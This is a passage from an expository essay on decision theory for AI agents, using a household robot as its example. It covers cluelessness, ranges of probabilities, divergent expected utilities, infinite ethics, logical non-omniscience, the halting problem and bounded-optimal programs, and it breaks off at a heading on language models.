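Lenman did not accept the **principle of indifference**, the rule that people who know nothing about two possibilities should treat them as equally likely. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow, even though the person's knowledge is the same in both cases.

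Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but she thinks abandoning it altogether would be a mistake. Medical statisticians often begin with a "flat" prior, which relies on a form of indifference, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's estimate of their risk. She thinks the principle plainly works in the old lady's case, because each story about helping has an exact counterpart about not helping.

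Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, tries to do without the principle. He argues that if we have no idea what an act's distant effects will be, they give us no reason to favour either option, so the reasons we can see decide the matter. On his view, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until a sceptic shows why we should revise that figure. He also denies that such a reason is weak because one life is a tiny fraction of everything at stake. He holds that a reason's strength depends on the absolute size of the benefit, so one life is as important as ever when much more is also at stake.

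That reply works better for a person than for a machine. A person can decline to form an opinion about the twenty-second century, but a program that leaves a term out of a sum gets the same result as one that sets the term to zero. The robot therefore treats the distant effects of its two acts as equal in expectation, even if its designer never stated that assumption.

It also matters that the equality is exact. Suppose an act has a near benefit of 1 and will lead to either a distant loss of 1,000,000 or a distant gain of the same size. If each has a probability of 0.5, the act's expected utility is 1. Now suppose the loss has a probability of 0.500001 and the gain 0.499999. The distant effects contribute

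−0.500001 × 1,000,000 + 0.499999 × 1,000,000 = −500,001 + 499,999 = −2

The expected distant loss of 2 outweighs the near benefit, so the act's expected utility is now −1. In general, if the near benefit is *b*, the distant stake is *S* and the probability of the loss is 1/2 + *d*, expected utility becomes negative when *d* exceeds *b*/(2*S*). In this example, this threshold is one in two million.

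Nobody could measure such a small imbalance. An estimate with a standard error of one in two million would take about a trillion trials, and each trial would have to run until the distant effect arrived. The robot can rely on the cancellation only if it has reason to think the probabilities are exactly equal, such as Greaves's matching stories.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases with matching stories **simple cluelessness**. In **complex cluelessness**, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be substantially better and other reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

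Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But saving a child also adds a person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families choose to have. Greaves considers the case where the population rises overall. There are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for by foreigners may make governments less inclined to provide their own.

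The principle of indifference does not help here. A story in which bednets lead to overcrowding has no equally plausible counterpart in which withholding bednets leads to overcrowding. The arguments that the world has too many people are also quite different from the arguments that it has too few, so nothing justifies giving each conclusion a probability of one half.

It is doubtful that many real acts belong on the simple side. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the defence of simple cases may achieve little if exact symmetry is unusual. The household robot's choice suggests that such symmetry is unusual. The delays on the road may be symmetrical, but calling the ambulance also makes it more likely that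 a man survives to eat, vote, spend money and perhaps have children. These effects are systematic, and with a million units at stake, a bias of one part in two million is enough to outweigh a benefit of 1.

Greaves notices that ordinary choices have the same structure, including whether to raise taxes, which job to take and whether to give up caffeine. Most people make them without much distress. She takes this as a sign that either the worry about charities is excessive or conflicting reasons do not cause it.

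### Ranges of probabilities

A designer could still require the robot to settle on one probability for overcrowding. Greaves allows that this may be the correct view, and that cluelessness may be only the difficulty of choosing a number. But when the evidence supports many numbers equally well, the robot's decision may depend on which one a programmer happened to enter.

The alternative is to give the robot the *set* of all probability distributions that fit its evidence. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) consider a choice between the bednet charity and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and a wish is worth 1 to a different child. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish and between 0.3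 and 0.8 with the bednets, since a larger population may use more of them.

The wish has an expected utility of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If *p* is the probability of running out with the bednets, their expected utility is

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

This is 15 when *p* = 0.3 and −60 when *p* = 0.8. The bednets are better if *p* is below 0.36 and worse if it is above, and there is not enough evidence to tell whether *p* is above or below 0.36.

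The robot then needs a new rule for choosing. Greaves compares three:

- An act is permissible unless some other act is better on *every* distribution in the set. Both charities are then permissible.
- An act is permissible only if no other act is better on *any* distribution. Neither charity is then permissible.
- Where the distributions disagree, it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible.

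The first rule lets the robot pick either charity, and Andreas Mogensen (2021) worried in *Maximal Cluelessness* that such a rule would permit almost anything. Chappell remarks that on such a view we might have as much reason to support a charity *for* malaria as one against it. The second rule leaves the robot with nothing to do. Greaves thinks the third comes closest to explaining why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but a robot cannot carry out an indeterminate instruction. A cautious designer could instead have the robot choose the act whose worst expected utility is highest. That gives a definite answer, but in this case the robot would grant the wish and let the other child die.

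The permissive rule can also lead the robot to miss a guaranteed gain, as Adam Elga showed in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose the robot's probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 if it does not, and a second bet wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it does not. Taking both bets wins 5 whatever the weather. The first has an expected value between −5 and 12.5 and the second between −7.5 and 10, so a robot that considers them one after the other may refuse both.

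Kollin and colleagues propose to set aside, or *bracket*, the effects that cause the trouble. Their simpler method ignores each person for whom it is unclear which act is better, then adds up the expected benefits to everyone else. In the charity case it ignores future generations and chooses the bednets, by 10 to 1. But the method can also choose an act that is certain to produce less total benefit. Suppose one act gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bill or Carol. Another gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bill and Carol the first act would have left out. If the robot has no idea which of them that is, it cannot tell which act is better for Bill or for Carol, so it ignores them both and chooses the first act because Ann gains 1 unit. That act produces a total of 11 and the other produces 20, whether Bill or Carol benefits.

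Their preferred method looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, the comparison is clear. Ann, Bill and Carol form such a group, so the robot chooses the act that produces 20. In the charity case the largest group is the two children, so the robot again chooses the bednets. Both methods can rank three acts in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that stops an agent from trading its way round the circle to a certain loss. Computation may also be a problem, because a program that checked every group would check 7 for three people and more than a billion for thirty.

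### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Even a set of probabilities covers only the possibilities on the robot's list. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody suggested until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. An engineer who chose a refrigerant in 1935 did not consider that outcome at all, rather than considering it and giving it too low a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *unawareness*, and compares it to neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century.

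Kollin and colleagues allow for a catch-all possibility that stands for everything the agent has not thought of. The robot can assign the missing probability to it, but the designer still has to say how good the catch-all is under each act. Its value can differ between acts, although the cancellation argument treats it as equal. The discovery about the ozone layer, for example, added one harm to the list and also gave chemists a reason to expect other unknown harms from gases that persist in the atmosphere, so what they had not yet discovered was not evenly balanced.

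Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, were debating this in 2026. The pessimists argued that we understand an act's total consequences too coarsely to say what an ideal reasoner would think of it, so impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer any act to any other. Critics replied that we should correct our estimates if we know which way they are biased, and keep them if we don't. The pessimists answered that the evidence points in several directions at once, which is different from having no evidence. Another criticism was that people also use coarse models with missing possibilities to plan a journey or a business, and nobody thinks they are clueless there. That seems right for the robot's effect on its owner this week, which the robot can check, but nobody has a similar record of success in estimating the next thousand years.

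### Sums that have no value

So far we have assumed that an act has an expected utility, even if nobody can find it. When there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome could be, the act may not have one.

The oldest example is the **St Petersburg game**, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. Suppose a machine can start a process that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the world gains 2^n years of happy life. The probability of that is 1/2^n, so the expected gain is

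(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. There is only a 1 in 512 chance of gaining more than a thousand years, yet a machine that maximised expected utility would give up any finite number of years to play. The game needs prizes without limit, and their probabilities must not shrink faster than the prizes grow. If the process could never produce more than 2^40 years, about a trillion, the expected gain would be only 41.

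Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2021) argued in *Infinite Prospects* that such games make it irrational to maximise the expectation of an unbounded utility. Suppose the machine has played one game and has not yet seen the result. It knows that once it looks, someone will offer to replace the result with a new game in exchange for 100 years. The machine will accept, because the result will be finite and the new game's expected utility is infinite. But before it looks, the old game is just as good as the new one. The machine can therefore foresee that looking will lead it to give up 100 years for no gain, and it would give up 50 to avoid looking. In Jill's case, free information was never harmful, because the value of perfect information could not be negative. The proof of that subtracts one expected utility from another, and here the difference is undefined because both are infinite.

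The **Pasadena game**, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, is stranger. The coin is the same, but the machine gains 2^n/n if the first head comes on an odd toss and loses that amount if it comes on an even one. The terms of the expectation are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the machine instead adds one gain and then two losses each time, 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same terms add up to about 0.35. They can be reordered to give −1,000 or any other number, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. The formula for expected utility sums over possible worlds without specifying their order, so it assigns this game no value. A program would still print a number, which would depend on the order in which its loop went through the worlds.

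### Unbounded utility and algorithmic probability

A designer might dismiss these games because nobody will offer them to a robot. Peter de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a very open-minded machine would face the problem in every decision. In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes the machine's act, coded as a whole number, and returns a result, also a whole number. The machine has observed finitely many acts and their results. The theorem has three conditions:

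1. The machine gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations.
2. Those probabilities never fall below some positive lower limit that a program could calculate for each function.
3. The size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least as great as some computable function that grows without limit.

The expected utility of any act whose result the machine does not already know is then undefined.

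An expected utility can have no value because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose the machine gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. One program, perhaps 1,000 bits long, fits all the observations so far and then returns 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. Its probability is about 10^−301, but multiplying the result by that probability still leaves a number with nearly ten billion digits. A program a few bits longer can return a far larger number. The terms of the expectation therefore never shrink towards zero, and the sum does not converge, whatever order they are added in.

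More evidence does not help, because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of observations. A utility that grows very slowly, such as the logarithm of the result, does not help either, because some programs produce results that grow too fast for it to offset. De Blanc concluded that a computable utility function has convergent expectations in this setting if and only if it is bounded. In a second paper, from 2009, he extended the result to machines that act repeatedly, though he admitted that one of its assumptions was not so plausible.

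Cloos's robot does not satisfy the first condition. Its expected utilities are finite because it considers a short list of household events and assigns zero probability to everything else. This is a sensible way to build a tea-making robot, but an engineer in 1935 could have used the same method to calculate an exact expected utility and still chosen the wrong refrigerant.

### Infinite worlds

The total can also be infinite in a single world. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, saving one more does not change the total. Even if a machine gives only a one-in-a-billion probability to an infinite total that exists whatever it does, and none to infinite suffering, every act has infinite expected utility, so calling the ambulance has the same expected utility as mopping the floor. If it does give some probability to infinite suffering, no act has a defined expected utility.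 Nick Bostrom called the result "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). It affects theories that add up everyone's well-being without discounting, including the utilitarian design.

A designer can try to repair this as Ramsey did, by ignoring whatever is the same under both acts. If the robot's act affects only finitely many people, the robot can add up the differences for those people and ignore the infinitely many others. But if the changes in who is born continue for ever, the differences may run 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so that their running total never settles.

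Impartiality causes a further difficulty. In an infinite world whose people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one act might make only the even-numbered people happy, and another only those whose number is a multiple of four. The first act is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. Yet both acts make infinitely many people happy and leave infinitely many unhappy, so a machine that considers only how many people have each level of well-being, and not who they are, cannot distinguish the acts.

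### What the remedies cost

**Comparing differences** also helps with some games whose expected utility is undefined. Nover and Hájek described the Altadena game, which pays 1 more than the Pasadena game for every sequence of tosses. Neither has an expected utility, but the difference between them is always 1, so the machine should choose Altadena. The machine cannot use this method to tell whether either game is better than nothing. The method can also conflict with the idea that games with identical odds are equally good. Let Z be the result of a St Petersburg game, and toss a separate coin. If it lands heads, let X be 2 and Y be 2Z, and if it lands tails, let X be 2Z and Y be 2. X, Y and Z all have the odds of a St Petersburg game. But X + Y is always 2 + 2Z, so by this method X and Y together are worth exactly 2 more than two copies of Z.

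Bounded utility removes the divergent sums. Suppose the machine's utility for a world with W good lives is 1 − e^(−W/10 billion), which never exceeds 1. The St Petersburg game and every act in de Blanc's model then have finite values. But the importance of one more life depends on how many there are already. With 10 billion good lives, one more counts for 37 per cent as much as the first, and with 100 billion, it counts for less than 1/20,000 as much. As with the square root at the dam, the number of people whom the robot cannot affect would change how much risk it should take. Such a machine also becomes extremely cautious once there are many good lives. It would prefer a guaranteed 100 billion to a 99.99 per cent chance of a billion times as many with a 0.01 per cent chance of none. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021)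 that a theory must either be timid in roughly this way, stake any certain good on a minute chance of something vastly better, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is easier to program. If the machine treats anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible, it ignores every result of the St Petersburg game after the thirteenth toss, and the game is worth 13. The same machine would dry tea towels over the stove, because it would ignore the 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire. The rule also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. The machine ignores a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the program lists it as a hundred kinds of disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. With enough detail, every possible world falls below the threshold. The rule also doesn't help with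 the distant loss of 1,000,000, because the probability of that loss was slightly more than one half.

**Stochastic dominance** ranks only some pairs of acts. One act dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach at least one level. The Altadena game dominates the Pasadena game. At the dam, one gate saves 900 people and the other has a 1 per cent chance of saving 100,000, so neither dominates.

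Christian Tarsney (2020) found that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose the machine is also unsure how many good lives there will be for reasons unconnected with the flood, and that the chance of this number being more than x away from its middle value is e^(−x/1,000,000), split equally between above and below. Whatever total we pick, the risky gate then has a higher chance of reaching it, so the risky gate dominates. If we replace 1,000,000 with 100,000, it no longer dominates, because it makes very low totals more likely. Tarsney's approach can therefore reproduce many of the choices that maximise expected utility, while leaving the machine free to refuse gambles that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

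The drawback is again that the choice depends on facts that no act can change. This is hard to avoid. Russell (2023) proved in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that stochastic dominance is inconsistent with two principles that utilitarians usually accept: that whatever is the same under both options should not matter, and that a large enough gain far away can make up for a loss nearby. His proof uses gambles like the St Petersburg game, so a machine that puts a fixed limit on the total value of any outcome can still satisfy all three conditions.

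## Deciding when to stop calculating

Even if every act has a finite expected utility, a robot has to stop calculating at some point and act. It could always simulate a few more futures or look one step further ahead. The right amount of calculation varies, so an amount fixed in advance by the designer would not suit every decision. The robot should think for longer about a new medicine than about which cup to use, and it should hardly think at all if its owner is choking.

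One natural solution is to let the robot apply expected utility to its own calculations, weighing the resources each would use against how much it is likely to improve the choice. The standard theory does not allow for this comparison because it assumes the agent has already done all its thinking.

### An agent who has finished every calculation

The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. An agent that obeys them fully therefore knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call **logical omniscience**. Such an agent may still not know whether it will rain tomorrow, so this is different from the omniscience that early critics thought a utilitarian machine would need. But the agent already has the answer to any calculation the robot could do from what it knows.

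L. J. Savage, who did much to create the modern theory, raised the difficulty himself in 1967. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) discusses Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the person to bet on the correct one, even if computing it would cost more than the prize.

Suppose the prize for naming the correct digit is worth 50 and all ten digits seem equally likely. A guess is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. Computing the digit first is worth 50 minus the utility lost by computing, so it makes sense only if that loss is below 45. An agent that obeys the axioms can't make this comparison, because it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 from the start.

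The solution is to treat an unfinished calculation as a kind of uncertainty. I. J. Good, who proposed that an ultra-intelligent machine would maximise expected utility, used the term **dynamic probability** for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player may give a move a 0.6 probability of winning and raise it to 0.9 after working through the replies, even though everything she worked out already followed from the position.

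The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something similar in his reply to Savage, also in 1967. He held that a rational person has to take account of a logical fact only once they know it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop a theory in which information can be available to an agent for one choice but not for another. They represent a single state of mind by several probability functions, each tied to a different condition of choice. When the agent's attention shifts, new obvious logical information becomes available, and the agent maximises expected utility using the function that applies.

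A household robot could easily have stored that its owner takes blood thinners and that blood thinners make a blow to the head dangerous, without having connected the two facts. Until something prompts it to connect them, it will treat his bumped head as minor.

These proposals let the robot be uncertain about mathematics but do not specify which probabilities it should use. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a long computation will output, and refines these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the algorithm's standard of success by comparison with a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the algorithm's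 probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. Roughly, the algorithm meets the standard if no trader with limited risk tolerance and a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it.

Suppose the algorithm kept a price of 50 cents on a share that pays a dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell one such share for each of a long series of digits. If the digits behave like random ones, she would pay out a dollar about one time in ten and make an average of 40 cents a share, so her total profit would grow without limit. To meet the standard, the algorithm has to lower its price to about 10 cents, the figure we used in Savage's bet. It can do this long before it has computed the digits.

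The guarantee concerns profits over an unlimited series of trades, so the robot cannot use it to decide how far to trust a particular price today. Still, it shows that probabilities for unproved mathematical statements need not be arbitrary.

### The halting problem

Some writers have argued that a machine cannot always know the right act, however long it calculates. They base this on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year may stop later or run for ever.

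In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) based a moral problem on this theorem. A former saboteur, who claims to have reformed, delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its complete code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a trolley into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The robot has all the information, chance plays no part, and exactly one of the two options is right. Englert and colleagues proved that no program can identify the right option in every such case, even if the switch software always responds quickly. However many inputs the robot tests, there is always a longer one it hasn't tried.

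The reason is easiest to see if we suppose that the saboteur has not reformed, and that her software contains a copy of the robot's checking program and applies it to the software itself. The software sends a trolley at the workers only if the copy's verdict is "release". The robot is then wrong whichever verdict it reaches, because the software is dangerous if the robot releases her and harmless if it detains her. If the robot never reaches a verdict, it holds her forever over software that would have hurt nobody.

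The robot can still choose well in this case. Suppose detaining her does 50 units of harm and an accident does 10,000. A robot that notices the copy of its own program in her code should detain her rather than release her, even though it would be wrong to call the software dangerous, because the harm is then 50 units instead of 10,000.

Suppose the code contains no such trick and the robot gives sabotage a probability of 0.01. Releasing her has an expected loss of 100, so the robot should hold her while it runs tests. It tries a million inputs and finds no fault. If such tests would catch sabotage nine times out of ten, the probability of sabotage falls to about 0.001 and the expected loss from releasing her falls to about 10. The robot should then release her, although it has not proved that the software is safe.

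The weak point in this calculation is the figure of nine times out of ten. A saboteur who knows how the robot tests software will choose a trigger that the tests are likely to miss, so the robot has to estimate how well she knows its methods. This may be very hard, but it is hard for a human inspector too, and the theorem is irrelevant to it.

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases their proof relies on might be rare and artificial. They also deliberately gave the robot no deadline, since a deadline would only make certainty harder to reach. For a robot that maximises expected utility, a deadline is one more reason to act on the probabilities it has. They recommend that manufacturers of autonomous machines supply a formal, computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This also avoids the theorem, because checking a finished proof always comes to an end. A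 robot that required such a proof would reject some sound software that lacked one, but it would never accept software that violated the specification.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the theorem to the machine's own reasoning. In his example, a military drone has locked onto an enemy base when civilians gather around the target. The drone starts to reconsider, and if it never finishes, it will carry out the strike it had already chosen. Passamonti argues that nobody could build a machine that could determine with certainty whether the drone will reach a new decision. He concludes that a drone that infers its moral principles from data is not a moral agent.

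But the theorem rules out a checker that works for *every* program, and the designer has to worry about only one. She can add a timer that stops the calculation after ten seconds and cancels the strike unless the drone's estimates by then clearly favour it. This program always reaches a decision. The decision may still be bad, and Passamonti could reply that a drone that cancels because its time ran out has not made a moral judgement. That objection depends on what counts as a judgement, not on the halting problem.

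The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is certain of the right act in every case. A machine can still weigh the outcomes by their probabilities when its time is up, but it needs some way to decide when to stop calculating.

### What one more calculation is worth

Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with Type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking were free, while an agent with Type II rationality also counts the cost of thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 into a method by which a program can choose its own calculations. The **value of computation** for a calculation *c* is

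V(c) = E[max_a EU_c(a)] − max_a EU(a) − cost(c)

Here EU(a) is the robot's present estimate of the expected utility of act *a*, and EU_c(a) is the estimate it will have after doing *c*. The E is an average over the possible results of *c*. The formula resembles the one for the value of a laboratory test in Jill's case, except that the robot gets its information by calculating.

Suppose the household robot has seen its owner fall. Act A, calling an ambulance, is worth 8. Act B is helping him into a chair and treating him at home. A detailed simulation of the fall would show that B is worth either 12 or 2. Before running it, the robot gives these results probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

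Without the simulation, B has an expected utility of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, so the robot chooses A and gets 8. If it runs the simulation, it will choose B when B turns out to be worth 12 and A otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.2. The simulation therefore adds 1.2, before subtracting any harm from the delay. If the delay does the man 0.5 units of harm, the robot should run the simulation, for a net gain of 0.7. If the delay does 1.5 units of harm, the robot should call the ambulance at once, because running the simulation would lower expected utility by 0.3 overall.

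Like Jill's laboratory test, a calculation is worth nothing if no result could change the choice, and worth less if it is unreliable. If the simulation gives the correct result for B only 80 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected utility to about 8.3, barely above A's 8, so the simulation is worth only 0.12.

The robot's present estimate for B must also equal the average of the estimates it might have after the simulation, weighted by their probabilities. Here, 5 is the weighted average of 12 and 2. If the robot expected the simulation to raise its estimate on average, it would already have a reason to raise it before running the simulation. A robot whose estimates break this rule will misjudge the value of its calculations.

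### Calculating whether to calculate

The robot had to do some arithmetic to find that the simulation was worth 1.2, and it needed the figures 0.3 and 0.7 before it could start. This preliminary work also takes time. Icard gives an example in which such work is worth the time it takes.

A scientist has to tell the local authorities whether the roads will be icy, and both outcomes are equally likely. A warning of ice has a utility of 15 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. A report of no ice has a utility of 10 if it is right and −25 if it is wrong. The scientist can attempt an exact calculation, which reduces utility by 2.5 and has a 0.6 probability of never finishing. If it finishes, it is right nine times out of ten. A Monte Carlo simulation also reduces utility by 2.5, but it always finishes and is right three times out of four. The scientist can also check beforehand whether the exact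 calculation would finish, which reduces utility by 1.

| Plan | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|
| Warn of ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check first, then use the exact calculation if it will finish and the simulation if not | 2.35 |

(Icard gives −1.125 for the simulation and 0.825 for the last plan, but the values here follow from his own probabilities and costs. The last plan comes out best either way.)

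The scientist could also ask whether the preliminary check is worth doing, and then whether *that* question is worth asking. In 1954 Savage suspected that treating calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist John Conlisk made the same point in a 1996 review of research on limited rationality. He argued that if thinking uses resources, finding the best amount of thinking to do about a problem is a new problem, which also uses resources and is usually harder than the original. The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that under certain conditions one can represent the whole endless series of problems as a single choice, but a robot in a kitchen cannot work through an infinite series to find the answer.

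It may also be infeasible to work out exactly when the robot should stop calculating. Suppose the robot could do any of twenty calculations before it acts, each with two possible results. Each calculation is then either not done, done with one result, or done with the other. That makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, situations in which the robot might have to decide whether to continue and which calculation to do next.

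Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2003 that several basic problems of this kind are NP-hard. One is dividing a limited amount of thinking time among separate decisions. If a hospital robot has a minute for thirty decisions, and each improves only after a certain number of seconds of thought, the robot has to find the best of about a billion possible sets of decisions to work on, and that search could use up the whole minute.

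Icard concludes that no agent can consult the theory in every situation. Consulting it is a form of deliberation, and by the theory's own standard an agent sometimes should not deliberate at all. The robot therefore needs something other than another calculation to make it stop calculating.

### Cheap rules for stopping

Hacking thought that the regress was harmless. A programmer who spends ten minutes deciding to run a simulation that takes a computer several hours can sensibly ignore the ten minutes. Icard points out that this argument works for the programmer only because the higher-level decision takes so little effort compared with the work it controls. Someone has to make sure that this is also true of the robot.

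The simplest way to limit the computation needed for the top decision is to consider only one calculation at a time. The robot estimates how much each available calculation would improve its choice if it acted immediately afterwards. It does the best one if the improvement is worth more than the time it takes, and otherwise it acts. Russell and Wefald's program learned its estimates from experience with different types of position in the board game Othello, and Icard reports that its search was thirteen times more efficient than the standard method. Estimates like these routinely break the rule that present estimates should equal the average of later ones, but they were close enough to be useful.

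One-step estimates can also lead a robot to stop too early. Suppose B is worth 12 if two independent conditions both hold and 2 otherwise, and each condition has a probability of one half. B's expected utility is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5, against 8 for A. Checking either condition reduces utility by 0.3. One favourable check raises B's expected utility only to 7, so the robot would still choose A. The one-step estimate of the check's value is therefore −0.3, and the robot stops. But a robot that plans to continue after a favourable first check has a 0.25 chance of finding that B is worth 12, which is 4 more than A. This raises its expected utility by 1, while the checks reduce it by 0.45 on average because the second is needed only half the time, so stopping forgoes an expected net gain of 0.55.

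Another approach is to give the machine a fixed rule based on something easy to observe. Icard tested one in a simulation with random decision problems, whose outcomes were worth between 0 and 100. Each program estimated the value of its options by drawing samples from a model of five variables and then chose the option that looked best. The average cost of a sample was 1.5. Seven programs always drew the same number of samples. An eighth drew between one and fifteen according to a five-line table, with more samples when they were cheap, and paid the price of an extra sample for looking up the number. These were the averages over 100,000 runs:

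| Samples drawn | Average utility after costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 7 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 61.1 |
| Set by the table | 68.5 |

The programs that always drew seven or nine samples did worse than the one that drew a single sample, so careful thought can easily lose more utility than it gains. The flexible program's advantage is less certain. As Icard describes the set-up, the utility deducted for each sample follows a bell curve that extends below zero, so in about 13 per cent of runs a sample would have added utility. The flexible program draws fifteen samples in those runs. Unless Icard excluded them, they could account for roughly its whole lead of 1.1 over the best fixed programs.

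Other researchers found a clearer benefit in sorting lists. Icard cites a program by Michail Lagoudakis and colleagues that chooses one of three sorting methods based on the list's length, and it sorts faster than any of the three methods alone. But such a rule is useful only for the task it was made for, so a rule for switching sorting methods would not help a robot decide how long to think about a stroke.

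Icard answers the regress with a monitor that makes one crude decision, whether to think or to act. Like a reflex, it responds to a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake and how much time is left. If the monitor selects thinking, the robot can work on any question, including how best to think about the problem. Once the robot has an answer, the monitor runs again. The robot can therefore reason about its own reasoning at any level without first having to justify doing so. This ends the regress, but whether the robot stops at a good moment depends on how well somebody has chosen the cues.

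### Finding the best program instead of the best act

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made that somebody part of the theory in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which *program* is best for a given machine, instead of asking which act is best or which calculation the machine should do next. In symbols, a program is **bounded-optimal** if it is

l* = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

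where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that it can run, E is the environment, and V is the expected utility of running program *l* on M in E. The time that a program spends thinking has no separate term. It counts because the world carries on while the machine thinks.

One of their illustrations was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second. One program reads 95 per cent of addresses correctly but needs two seconds for each, so it misses every other letter and sorts 47.5 per cent of the mail correctly. Another reads 80 per cent correctly and needs only half a second, so it does much better on this machine. On a processor four times as fast, the slower program can keep up with the mail and is the better choice.

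A bounded-optimal program may misread a particular letter that another program would have read correctly, just as the best treatment for most patients may harm one of them. It also does not have to work out whether its way of reasoning is worth the time; the regress stops because the designer has already made that comparison.

The best program for a particular machine may be extremely hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a processor faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. A program can meet this standard even when the deadline is unknown. Suppose the designer has a good program for any known time limit. The robot can run it with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keep the latest result. If it has to act after 30 seconds, it has finished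 the eight-second run and is still running the sixteen-second one. The last finished run always had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

To compare programs in this way, the designer needs to know a good deal:

- which situations the robot will meet, and how often
- how long each program takes on the robot's processor, including in the worst cases
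- how much harm a delay does in each kind of situation
- how good the outcomes are, so that she can score the programs at all.

She also has to choose a manageable set of programs to compare, since there are about 10^30 strings of just 100 bits. Icard similarly says that one can optimise only part of an agent while holding the rest fixed.

The designer is a limited reasoner too, and must at some point stop looking for better programs. In that sense the regress has moved to her. But she has weeks instead of seconds, and her work can improve every decision that the robots will make. Suppose a series of experiments uses up 100,000 units of utility and improves each decision by only 0.01. Ten thousand robots that each make a hundred decisions a day will make up for this loss in ten days. The same experiments would not be justified for a single decision, such as what to do about a man on a kitchen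 floor.

This arrangement is only as good as the designer's knowledge of the environment. If she tuned the stopping rule on healthy adults and most of the robots go to people over eighty, all ten thousand will deliberate for too long when someone falls. A robot that could work out the value of its own calculations might detect that delays now do more harm. A sensible design would probably combine the two, with a fixed rule for emergencies and some ability to revise it when there is time.

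### Language models that learn how long to reason

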